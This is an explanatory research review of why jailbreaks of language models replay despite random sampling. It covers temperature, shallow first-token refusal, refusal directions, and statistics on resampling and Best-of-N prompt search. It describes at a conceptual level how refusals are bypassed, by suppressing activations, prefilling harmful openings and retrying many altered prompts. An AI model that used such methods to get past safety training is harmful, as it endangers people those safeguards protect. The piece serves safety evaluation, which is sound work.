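# Why jailbreaks can be repeated even though language models sample their answers at random

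## Sampling, temperature and what it means to repeat a jailbreak

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse.

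Chatbots usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same question sent twice gets two differently worded answers. Many jailbreaks still work repeatedly, because the model and the prompt together fix the probability of a harmful answer, and the random draw decides only how a single attempt turns out. Repeating the prompt many times gives an estimate of that probability, just as tossing a loaded coin many times gives an estimate of its bias even though no single toss can be predicted.

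How repeatable a jailbreak is therefore depends on that probability, on the temperature (a setting that controls how random the draw is) and on what people mean by "repeat", which matters more than they tend to notice.

### How a model picks its words

For each position in an answer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

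probability of token i = exp(s_i / T) / (sum of exp(s_j / T) over all tokens j)

Here s_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature. In sampling, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text to draw the next token. Each draw affects every later calculation, so a different opening may lead to a completely different answer.

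Dividing the scores by a small T widens the gaps between them, so the most likely token gets nearly all of the probability. A large T narrows the gaps and spreads the probability more evenly. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. In theory, greedy decoding always returns the same text for the same prompt, but hosted models can give varying answers even at temperature zero because of how servers do their arithmetic.

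The random numbers come from an algorithm that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed, prompt, settings and arithmetic produce the same draws and therefore the same answer. A new seed gives new draws from the same probabilities. To estimate how often something happens, researchers run the same prompt with many seeds. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) used ten seeds at each of three temperatures on seven open models. The highest temperature was 2, which used to produce gibberish because it flattens the distribution and makes nonsensical tokens too likely. Newer sampling rules keep the text readable at such temperatures by removing unlikely tokens before the draw.

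### Refusal and its opening words

After its first round of training, a model simply continues text, harmful or not. Developers then train it further on model answers written by people and on ratings of its own answers, until it declines harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the Llama and Gemma models of that time, this further training mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT with "I am unable" in 96.7 percent. Over the course of a harmful answer, the token probabilities of models with and without the further training differed sharply at the start and much less later on.

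Qi and colleagues also tested the models without safety training. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but this fell to 2.1 percent when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. In the safety-trained models, supplying the first several tokens of a harmful answer raised the rate of harmful continuations from near zero to over 50 percent. The researchers suggest a plausible reason: people rarely write training examples that begin to help and then refuse, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the training to penalize.

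Newer models behave similarly. Howard and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B, under greedy decoding, refused 91 harmful requests in one benchmark and began 87 of those refusals with "I'm sorry, but I". They could also predict refusal before the model had written anything. In each of seven models, a linear formula applied to the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt separated prompts the model would refuse from prompts it would answer, with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996. (AUROC is the chance that the formula ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one; guessing gives 0.5.) So the wording of a refusal mostly expresses something the model has already computed.

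Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on one direction in each model's internal activations. A direction here is a weighted combination of the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Suppressing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers said they did not know what the direction means, and that it might stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than for refusal itself.

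Later work makes it look too strong to say that a single direction governs refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe and underspecified requests, and finds a distinct direction for each, although steering along any of them has much the same effect on how readily the model refuses. Other studies, reviewed in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026), found that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. A small number of internal signals still seem to largely govern refusal, which is enough to justify a very simple model of what happens when an answer begins.

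### A model with two options

Suppose that the first step of an answer is a choice between two tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a harmful answer. Let D be the score of the refusing token minus the score of the complying one. With only two tokens the softmax reduces to

p = 1 / (1 + exp(D / T))

where p is the chance that the model complies. D is more than a teaching device. Arditi and colleagues measured something very close to it: they added up the probabilities of the tokens with which a given model usually begins its refusals, and took the logarithm of the ratio between that sum and the probability of everything else. With two options and T = 1, their measure equals D.

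Take one prompt on which refusal leads by 2 and another on which compliance leads by 2.

| Score gap D | p at T = 0.5 | p at T = 1 | p at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (refusal leads) | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.269 |
| −2 (compliance leads) | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.731 |

On the prompt where refusal leads, the model complies about once in eight attempts at the ordinary temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces this to about once in 56, and greedy decoding reduces it to zero, so a low temperature does protect in this case. If a jailbreak pushes the gap past zero, to −2, the model complies in most attempts at every temperature in the table. Lowering the temperature then makes the jailbreak more repeatable, because only the randomness was producing the occasional refusal. The jailbreak works 98 times in 100 at T = 0.5 and every time under greedy decoding.

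The two rows also add up to 1 in each column. A test set with equal numbers of both prompts would therefore show an average success rate of 50 percent at every temperature, and a tester who looked only at the average would conclude that temperature has no effect. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, saw a milder version of this in real data. They put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models from 2023 and drew 49 answers per request under each of 49 settings. Around 20 percent of single answers were harmful at all but the highest temperatures. But the probabilities for many individual requests fell as the temperature rose, while others increased from zero to small values, as the two-option model predicts for a mixture of prompts on both sides of zero.

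### Where the two-option model breaks down

When D is above zero, the formula can never give a p above one half, however high the temperature. With a real vocabulary, p can go higher. If one refusing token has a score of 5 and twenty other openings, all of which lead to compliance, have a score of 0 each, the chance of complying at T = 1 is 0.119, the same as in the table. At T = 2 it is 0.62, because the higher temperature makes all twenty of those openings more likely. Rules that cut off unlikely tokens reduce this effect, but the two-option model probably still understates how much very high temperatures reduce the chance of refusal when there are many alternatives.

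A more serious worry is that the model is based only on the first token, while answers have hundreds. Researchers often use the same shortcut, since reading off one token takes much less work than generating and grading a whole answer. Kumar and Ahuja tested it on pairs of prompts, each made up of a plain harmful request that a model refused and a jailbroken version that it answered. They checked whether both answers began with the same word. This happened in 102 of 1,018 pairs (10.0 percent) for Llama-3.1-8B and 82 of 1,504 (5.5 percent) for Gemma-2-2B. The first word therefore distinguished refusal from compliance in about 90 percent of pairs for Llama and 95 percent for Gemma. The exceptions cluster in a few families of jailbreak. They include answers that begin with a stock refusal and then comply, which a tester who looks only at the opening would wrongly record as refusals.

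Models can also start to comply and then refuse, though this seems to be uncommon. Howard and colleagues examined the refusals that their list of typical refusal openings had missed, and only 4.3 percent of them opened as if complying; most were deflections, objections or refusals in unusual words. Still, the evidence supports a looser cut-off than the first token. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that the first refusing token typically appears within the first 20 tokens of a refusal. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal signal that something is wrong grows stronger as a harmful answer goes on. The signal is clearest when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of the answer, which can trigger a refusal there. The two-option model doesn't account for a switch from compliance to refusal partway through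 an answer.

The shortcut works least well for reasoning models, which write out their thinking at length before they answer. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, sampled answers to harmful requests from two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The vast majority began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", including many that went on to refuse, so the first word is nearly useless for predicting what follows. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found the same in four other open reasoning models. A predictor given only the first word of the thinking did little or no better than chance, while one given the model's internal state at that word did well, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95.

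So the signal is present at the start even when the words don't show it. The start also seems to affect the outcome causally. When Yang and colleagues forced the first word to be "Safety", the share of harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 37 to 4 percent in the eight-billion-parameter model and from 49 to 20 percent in the seven-billion one. Ri and colleagues cut the thinking off after its first fifth and sampled eight final answers from that point. On a scale where 0 means that all eight agree on whether to refuse and 1 means an even split, the average disagreement was below 0.2. Randomness therefore has most of its effect early in these models. For a reasoning model, D is better understood as a gap in the internal state near the beginning, which the words may or may not show, than as a gap between two words.

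### Three ways for a jailbreak to repeat

Someone who reports that a jailbreak "reproduces" may mean that the model returned the same text again. This hardly ever happens under sampling. If each token of a 100-token answer had a 90 percent chance of recurring, the whole answer would recur about once in 38,000 attempts. A harmful answer is just as harmful when worded differently, so checking for identical text, though useful for testing whether software is deterministic, is a poor test of whether a model is safe.

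A looser meaning is that the jailbreak works at least once in n attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has success probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The strictest meaning is that the jailbreak works every time, which has probability

p^n

These formulas can make a strong refusal look weak and a weak one look strong. At T = 1, the prompt in the table that the model usually refuses has p = 0.119. The model refuses it about seven times out of eight, yet 20 attempts have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one harmful answer. The prompt that the model usually complies with has p = 0.881, so it is more than seven times as likely to succeed on any one attempt, but it has only a 28 percent chance of succeeding ten times out of ten. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 reduces the first prompt's chance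 of at least one success in 20 from 92 to 30 percent and raises the second prompt's chance of ten out of ten from 28 to 83 percent.

Published figures mix these criteria more often than they should. The figure usually reported is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which testers count the jailbreak as successful, and it depends on how many attempts each request gets. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize an older comparison on Llama 2 13B in which one jailbreaking method scored 89 percent and another 31 percent. The first method's score was based on the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the second method's was based on a single answer. With 392 attempts, a request with a p of just 0.01 yields at least one harmful answer 98 percent of the time. The first method may still be the better one, but we can't tell from these two scores.

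### Randomness as noise and randomness as a cause

Chouldechova and colleagues borrow a distinction from statistics that helps here. The probability p is the quantity a tester wants to know, and the success rate in some batch of attempts is an estimate of it. Randomness is noise if p is stable and each draw only reveals it. With p = 0.119, a batch of 100 attempts will usually contain somewhere between 6 and 18 harmful answers. A tester who gets 8 on one day and 15 on the next has no reason to think that the model has changed. A tester who stops after ten attempts has a 28 percent chance of seeing nothing but refusals, and may wrongly call the model safe. (The labels add noise of their own, since the automated judges that sort harmful answers from refusals make mistakes.)

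Random sampling is a cause of a harmful answer if the answer would not occur without it. The natural comparison is with greedy decoding, which always refuses the prompt where refusal leads by 2. Every harmful answer to that prompt therefore depends on an unlikely draw. Qi and colleagues describe how this can happen in a real model. In their account, if safety training has mainly made a short refusing opening more likely, a random draw may miss that opening, and little in the rest of the answer will return the model to refusing.

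A single prompt can show both a stable weakness and the effect of chance. Random sampling produces each of the 12 or so harmful answers in 100, but the model and the prompt determine that rate, so the next batch will have about the same rate. On the prompt where compliance is the most likely response, greedy decoding already gives the harmful answer, and sampling causes only the refusals.

Howard and colleagues took prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding and sampled answers to them at T = 2. On average, the models still refused 91.9 percent of the time. But random sampling led between 14.5 and 38.2 percent of the prompts, depending on the model, to produce at least one coherent non-refusal in ten draws. If every prompt had the same 8.1 percent chance of losing its refusal on each draw, about 57 percent would have lost it at least once in ten, well above the figure for even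 the worst model. Some prompts must therefore lose their refusals repeatedly while others keep being refused. The true gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, since some of the lost refusals may have been garbled text. The prompts also included harmless ones that the models had refused needlessly, so a non-refusal was not always a harmful answer.

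## Asking the same harmful request under twenty sampling settings

To see how random sampling affects refusals, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, kept each request fixed and changed only the sampling settings. The test used 876 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections that safety researchers often use. Four open models answered them: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. (8B means 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.) Each model answered each request at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five seeds at each temperature, for a total of 20 settings and 70,080 answers.

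Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, as partial (limited help with warnings) or as full compliance. Larsen first posted the study in December 2025 and revised it in October 2026.

### Measuring agreement among twenty answers

Larsen's stability index is the share of a request's answers that have the most common label. One request for copyrighted text, for example, produced 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full compliances, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. The index is 1 when all 20 labels match, and with three possible labels it can't fall below 7/20, or 0.35. Larsen calls a request unstable when its index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 answers share a label. A looser measure is the flip rate, the share of requests whose label changes at least once.

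| Model | Requests that flip | Requests with an index below 0.8 | Mean index | Answers that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 0.965 | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 0.938 | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 0.944 | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 0.938 | 92.5% |

In every model, more than 70 percent of the requests kept the same label under all 20 sampling settings.

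A model that complies all twenty times gets the same index as one that refuses all twenty times, so a high index doesn't mean a model is safe. Gemma 3 12B gave the most consistent answers and refused least often. Larsen suggested that more stable models might be less cautious, but four models are too few to establish a trade-off.

The flip rate also depends heavily on how the tester counts. A single answer with a different label counts as a flip, so a longer test finds more flips even if the model stays the same. If a request has a 5 percent chance of getting an unusual label on each attempt, it will flip in 23 percent of five-answer tests and 64 percent of twenty-answer tests. Across the four models, 24.9 percent of requests flipped under the three-label scheme. The figure fell to 17.8 percent when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4 percent when he counted them as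 refusals. More than half of the flips were therefore changes between refusing outright and helping a little, with warnings. The flip rate also varied with the judge. For the same Llama 3.1 8B answers, it was 32 percent with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 27.3 percent with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Which requests waver

Temperature accounts for much of the wavering. Among the five answers that a request received at a single temperature, the average flip rate across models rose from 7.8 percent at temperature zero to 19.4 percent at temperature one. (The flips at zero can't come from random draws of words, and probably reflect server arithmetic and errors by the judge.)

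Most safety tests use a single answer per request, so Larsen also checked how often one answer from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority of the five at the same temperature. It agreed for 98.7 percent of requests at temperature 0, 95.1 percent at 0.3, 92.8 percent at 0.7 and 90.3 percent at 1. These figures are somewhat too high because the single answer is one of the five used to determine the majority. If the model were equally likely to refuse or comply with a request, this test would show 69 percent agreement, although a new answer would match the majority only half the time.

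The "instability of safety" is concentrated in a minority of requests, so the data don't support the idea that any harmful request might slip through on an unlucky draw. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 92.5 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers had the most common label for their request. If the other 7.5 percent had been scattered evenly over the requests, about 79 percent of requests would have had at least one minority label in 20 answers. Only 32 percent did, and those averaged nearly five minority labels each. Some of this variation comes from temperature, since a request that the model refuses at temperature zero may get mixed answers at temperature one.

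The least stable requests mostly involved copyright, such as those for song lyrics or passages from books, and the model varied between refusing, quoting a little and complying. In the first version of the study, requests with alarming words such as "bomb" were slightly more stable than average, and requests of several sentences were less stable. A classifier using only such surface features could separate unstable from stable requests with an AUROC of 0.70. This is well above guessing but far from reliable, so the wording of a request explains only part of its stability.

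People also disagree about how a model should handle copyright requests, so some of the instability may reflect unclear rules more than weak safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activity from another benchmark. They judged that complying would clearly break the relevant company policy in one case, clearly would not in two, and was borderline in the other seven. Inconsistent responses to borderline requests don't necessarily make a model dangerous.

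Larsen's strongest argument for treating instability as a danger is a count of full compliances. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model (13 percent), at least one of the 20 answers complied fully. Larsen estimated how many attempts each of these would need, on average, to get the first full compliance. The median was two, which corresponds to a compliance probability of about one half, so in about half of these cases the model complied at least roughly every second time. The weakness is real, but a tester would usually find it within a few attempts, and the term "unstable refusal" understates how often the model complies in such cases.

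The study can't precisely measure each request's probability of compliance, because it has only five answers per request at each temperature. A request with a 10 percent chance of compliance would produce no compliant answers in 59 percent of such batches. The study also has no second, independent batch to show whether the same requests would again get mixed answers at the same rate.

### Why the average can stay flat

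Flips more than double between temperature zero and one, but the share of harmful answers does not necessarily rise with them. In a Llama 2 experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, that share stayed mostly flat as temperature rose, because the probability of a harmful answer increased for some requests and decreased for others. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 attempts did increase with temperature.

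In a hypothetical set of 100 harmful requests, a model at temperature zero always answers 20 and always refuses the other 80. At a higher temperature, it refuses each of the first 20 one time in five, answers each of 40 others one time in ten, and still always refuses the remaining 40.

| | Temperature zero | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| p for 20 requests that the model answers | 1 | 0.8 |
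| p for 40 requests that it refuses weakly | 0 | 0.1 |
| p for 40 requests that it refuses firmly | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful share of single answers | 20% | 20% |
| Requests with mixed results in 5 answers | 0% | 30% |
| Requests with a harmful answer in 49 attempts | 20% | 60% |

The higher temperature removes four harmful answers per hundred from the first group and adds four in the second, so the average doesn't change. But 60 of the requests now have mixed results if the tester samples enough times. Larsen's flip rate depends on the spread of the probabilities, while the single-answer success rate is their average, so one can change while the other stays the same.

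An earlier study concluded that certain sampling settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues reran its experiment and attributed most of the apparent effect to combining random settings with a rule that counts the best of many answers.

The cancellation needn't be exact. Llama 2 7B showed a clearer rise in its average than the 13B model. One would expect a rise when a model starts out refusing nearly everything, because a higher temperature has few harmful answers to remove. The average can also fall. In the first version of Larsen's study, Llama 3.1 8B complied fully in only 3.0 percent of answers at temperature one, its lowest rate at any temperature, which Larsen attributed to less coherent text.

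Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found a similarly flat average in newer models. The study used 90 plain requests from 18 risk categories, with 100 answers to each at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. It counted an answer as a failure unless it was both safe and coherent, so failures included gibberish and vague answers that never quite refuse. Failures occurred even at temperature zero, and their rate barely changed with temperature in GPT-4o, Gemma 3n E4B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In GPT-OSS 20B, the rate fell from about 8 percent to about 3 percent as temperature rose. But at temperature zero, 6.1 percent of that model's answers were gibberish and only 1.3 percent were harmful text, so most of the fall must come from fewer garbled answers and is not good evidence that a higher temperature made the model safer.

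### What more answers reveal

Broadwater's further conclusion that short tests hide failures seems too strong. The evidence is that Gemma 3n E4B had a safety score of 0.978 out of 1 with three answers per request at temperature zero, but failed 19.5 percent of the time with 100 answers at the same temperature. Taking more answers makes an average more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it, so the number of answers alone can't explain such a gap. The short test gave half credit for vague answers, and scoring the 100-answer test the same way would give about 0.88. The rest of the difference presumably comes from grading.

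The number of answers sampled does affect the share of requests that produce at least one harmful answer. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) took one to five answers per request from several small models and found that this share rose with each added answer. Most of the increase came by about the third answer, and they conclude that three answers reveal most of the vulnerability a tester could observe in practice. They classified answers using simple rules based on refusals or on text resembling instructions, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

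The advice to stop at three is more doubtful. Easy requests break within the first few attempts, and the curve then flattens for a while even if many other requests have a small chance of breaking. A request with p = 0.02 has a 6 percent chance of producing a harmful answer in three attempts, 10 percent in five and 87 percent in a hundred. Larsen also recommends at least three answers, but for a different purpose. Three are usually enough to find the most common label, which is easier than finding a rare harmful answer.

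In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 unaltered AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. With one answer per request, none of the 50 succeeded under any of three judging methods. With 100 answers per request, the share that succeeded at least once was 100 percent under a check for refusal phrases, 80 percent under a trained classifier and 50 percent under a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were. The check for refusal phrases counted incoherent text as success. One of the researchers read through the answers and informally estimated the share at roughly 42 percent.

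Even the lower figures are striking after a first round with no successes, but the model need not have changed between rounds, and its refusals could have been real. A request with a 0.7 percent chance of getting a harmful answer on each attempt has about an even chance of getting at least one in 100 attempts, yet it will get none in three attempts 98 percent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers unlikely without ruling them out. They leave open how many of the extra successes are mistakes by the judges. Such mistakes are a serious possibility because even a small error rate adds up over 100 answers. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 percent of refusals would mark 63 percent of requests as broken even if the model refused every time.

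Llama 2 is an old model, and ordinary sampling gets past the refusals of newer models less often. When Howard and colleagues tested models at temperature one, 94.0 to 99.7 percent of greedy refusals persisted, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Depending on the model, 3.2 to 17.2 percent of the refused prompts produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten answers. The lowest rate, 3.2 percent, was for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that gave inconsistent results on more than a quarter of requests in Larsen's study. Differences in method probably explain much of this contrast. Unlike Larsen, Howard and colleagues started only from prompts that the model had refused, used two labels instead of three, and cut off unlikely tokens before each draw.

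Their results also show that most lost refusals come from a minority of prompts. At temperature one, Qwen 2.5 7B lost about 5.5 percent of its refusals on any one draw. If the risk had been equal for all prompts, 43 percent would have lost their refusal at least once within ten draws, but only 17.2 percent did. Those prompts lost their refusal in up to about a third of the draws.

Evidence on the largest commercial models is thinner, and the most relevant comes from harmless requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether models give way after refusing. The researchers took harmless requests that a model had refused once and asked each of them four more times. The share that got at least one refusal and at least one answer ranged from 1.9 percent for GPT-5.6 sol to 15.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 5 at 10.1 percent.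 But the figure for GPT-5.6 sol could be anywhere from 1.1 to 29.1 percent, depending on how the researchers treated answers on which their two judges disagreed, and that range is too wide for ranking the models. The results do suggest that in large models, as in small ones, most first refusals hold when someone asks again, and that the disputed labels belong mainly to borderline answers.

### What plain requests leave open about jailbreaks

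As Larsen acknowledges, a model's answers to a plain request are a poor guide to its answers when the request is jailbroken. Suppose that a model refuses a plain request in all 20 settings. In the two-option model, one jailbreak might bring the gap between refusing and complying close to zero, so that the model complies about half the time. Another might push the gap far past zero, so that the model complies almost every time. The 20 refusals don't help to predict which will happen, because they show only that the model favors refusing when there is no jailbreak.

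Twenty refusals in a row don't show exactly how low p is. They would have less than a 5 percent chance of happening if p were above 14 percent, but they are compatible with a p of 1 or 2 percent. With five refusals at one temperature, the limit is about 45 percent. Most of Larsen's stable refusals probably have a p far below these limits, since otherwise more requests would have flipped, but the data don't show which are close to zero and which are merely low.

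Larsen's requests also differ from jailbreaks in how they were selected. They came from existing collections, regardless of how the four models would answer them, whereas people keep and share a jailbreak because it has worked at least once. Some jailbreaks will have worked that once by chance.

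## Replaying prompts that broke a model once

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested how often a jailbreak that has worked once will work again. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, they sent successful prompts back to the same models, unchanged, 100 times each. They had found these prompts by trying altered copies of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, each with small random changes that left its meaning readable. For each request, they sent each copy once, at temperature 1, and stopped at the first harmful answer or after 10,000 copies. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and the researchers read every answer it flagged as harmful.

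The search's eventual success rate ranged from 50 percent of the requests on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 95 percent on GPT-4o mini. A single unaltered request almost never worked, with a success rate of 0.6 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and zero on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates are of less lasting interest than the gap between a prompt's first success and its success rate when replayed.

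### How often the prompts worked again

The replay rate is the share of fresh attempts that succeed when someone resends a prompt that worked once. Hughes and colleagues report these averages for each model:

| Model | Text, temperature 1 | Text, temperature 0 | Images, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% | 27.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% | 32.1% |
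| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% | 29.3% |

At temperature 1, most replays failed on every model. For the image column, the researchers put the request into a picture and altered its appearance. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest replay rate for text and the second highest for images, so replay reliability depends on the kind of prompt as well as the model.

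The overall averages that Hughes and colleagues quote are inconsistent with each other and with these rows. They give about 20 percent in the introduction, 30 percent for text at temperature 1 in the main discussion, and 32 percent at temperature 1 against 47 percent at temperature 0 in the table's caption. The text rows average 28.6 percent at temperature 1 and 32.8 percent at temperature 0. Weighting each model by the number of requests for which the search found a jailbreak gives about 30 and 34 percent, which could explain the 30 but not the 47. The rows are safer to rely on, and in them lowering the temperature to zero raised the average replay rate only slightly.

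Prompts also differ widely in how often they work again, which an average hides. The researchers replayed spoken requests to Gemini 1.5 Flash 200 times each. The requests succeeded 15 percent of the time on average, but the median was only about 2 percent. If every prompt had had a 15 percent chance, nearly all of them would have succeeded between 20 and 40 times, but half succeeded about four times or fewer. A minority of prompts that worked often must have pulled up the average, while most of the others had worked the first time largely by luck.

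### Why one success promises too much

Suppose that a tester sends many different prompts once each and keeps the ones that work. A prompt with success probability p has a chance p of being among them, so the kept prompts include good ones more often than the original collection did, but they also include some poor ones that got lucky. If f(p) is the share of the original prompts that have probability p, then their share among the kept prompts is p × f(p) / E[p], where E[p] is the average of p over all the prompts sent. Multiplying each p by its share among the kept prompts and adding up gives

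expected replay rate = E[p²] / E[p]

A tester tries 100 prompts once each and keeps the ones that break the model. If 90 of the prompts each succeed with probability 0.02 and the other 10 with probability 0.8, the tester keeps an average of 1.8 from the first group and 8 from the second. The expected success rate when the kept prompts are replayed is (90 × 0.02² + 10 × 0.8²) / 9.8, or 66 percent. About a third of the replays therefore fail, even though the model hasn't changed.

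The result depends heavily on how rare the good prompts are:

| Prompts with p = 0.8 | Prompts with p = 0.02 | Average p | Successes that come from p = 0.02 | Expected replay rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 9.8% | 18% | 66% |
| 2 | 98 | 3.6% | 55% | 37% |
| 0 | 100 | 2.0% | 100% | 2% |

The same formula can be written as E[p] + Var(p) / E[p], where Var(p) is the variance, a measure of how widely p varies from prompt to prompt. The variance can't be negative, so the kept prompts are on average at least as likely to work as those in the original collection. Their replay rate is disappointing only in comparison with their one success in one attempt. If all the prompts have the same p, the kept prompts differ from the rest only by luck, and the replay rate is p.

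Hughes and colleagues kept the first successful copy of each request, so the formula applies to the copies of one request at a time, and the published rates are averages over requests. To use the formula, one would want to know how often an average copy works. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) provides this figure for another model, Llama 3 8B. It tested 5,000 altered copies of each of the same 159 requests, and 26,946 of the 795,000 copies succeeded, or 3.4 percent.

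That is close to the average in the second row of the table, where the expected replay rate is 37 percent. The match proves little, because the models differ and many other mixtures have the same average. Still, if an average copy worked about as rarely on the models that Hughes and colleagues tested, some copies of a request would have to be far more effective than others to produce replay rates of 15 to 46 percent.

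The success rate falls only once. If a tester replays the kept prompts 100 times, then replays them all another 100 times, both batches should have about the same success rate, because the second involves no new selection. Broadwater found similar stability in a calibration run with a fixed set of prompts that nobody had selected for success. Over repeated samples, failure rates stayed at about 5.4 percent at temperature 0 and 7.6 percent at temperature 1.

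The judge's mistakes can also lower the replay rate. If a model refused every copy and the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 1,000, a search through 10,000 copies would almost certainly produce a false success, and that prompt would have a replay rate of 0.1 percent. Hughes and colleagues reduced this effect by reading the flagged answers, so false alarms probably don't explain much of the drop in their experiment.

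### Two groups at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the kept prompts split into two groups. Some succeeded in nearly all of their 100 replays and others in nearly none. The two-option model predicts this, since greedy decoding pushes every p to 0 or 1. (Server arithmetic kept the split from being perfect.)

The average replay rate at temperature zero is therefore a rough estimate of the share of kept prompts that the model complied with by default. It was about half for the two Claude models, a little over a quarter for the two GPT models and 15 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The remaining prompts had needed a less likely draw of words to succeed. The estimate is rough because greedy decoding follows a single path through an answer, and that path can end in a refusal even if most sampled answers comply.

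The split also explains why the averages at the two temperatures are so close. As with plain requests, gains on some prompts largely offset losses on others. Hughes and colleagues describe the jailbreaks as more reliable at temperature zero, and the average was higher there for every model, by 0.1 to 7.9 percentage points, but many individual prompts stopped working altogether.

### Luck in the copy and luck in the answer

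Hughes and colleagues conclude that their search works by exploiting randomness in the system rather than by discovering reliable harmful patterns. The low replay rates at temperature 1 and the median of 2 percent for speech support this reading. The researchers also found very little that successful alterations had in common. None of 480 random alterations broke more than 4 percent of the spoken requests. A classifier given each alteration's settings and an encoding of the original recording separated successes from failures with an AUROC of only 0.65. When the researchers applied one fixed alteration to the spoken requests and kept resending them, the share they succeeded on still rose with the number of attempts, though much more slowly, so a fresh draw of the answer was sometimes enough.

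But the choice of a copy and the draw of words in the answer are separate sources of randomness. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) builds a mathematical model on this distinction. A random search can find a prompt that then works nearly every time, just as someone trying keys at random can find the one that fits the lock. Two of the controls that Hughes and colleagues ran suggest that their search often found such prompts.

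In the first control, they sent each request 500 times at temperature 1 without altering it. This succeeded far less often than sending 500 different altered copies, though the two should have done about equally well if random sampling accounted for most of the successes. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the altered copies succeeded on 24 to 68 percent of the text requests, 3.5 to 22 times as many as the unaltered copies. With images on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the altered copies succeeded on 56 percent of requests and the unaltered copies on none. At temperature zero, resending the unaltered text barely raised the success rate on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

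The second control was to run the whole search again at temperature zero, which removes the random draw of words but keeps the random choice of copies. For text, this reduced the success rate by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, from about 50 to 22 percent. More than half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's successes on text therefore depended on the random draw of words. This fits with the replays, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had the least reliable text prompts and Claude 3 Opus had some of the most reliable. The losses for speech were larger.

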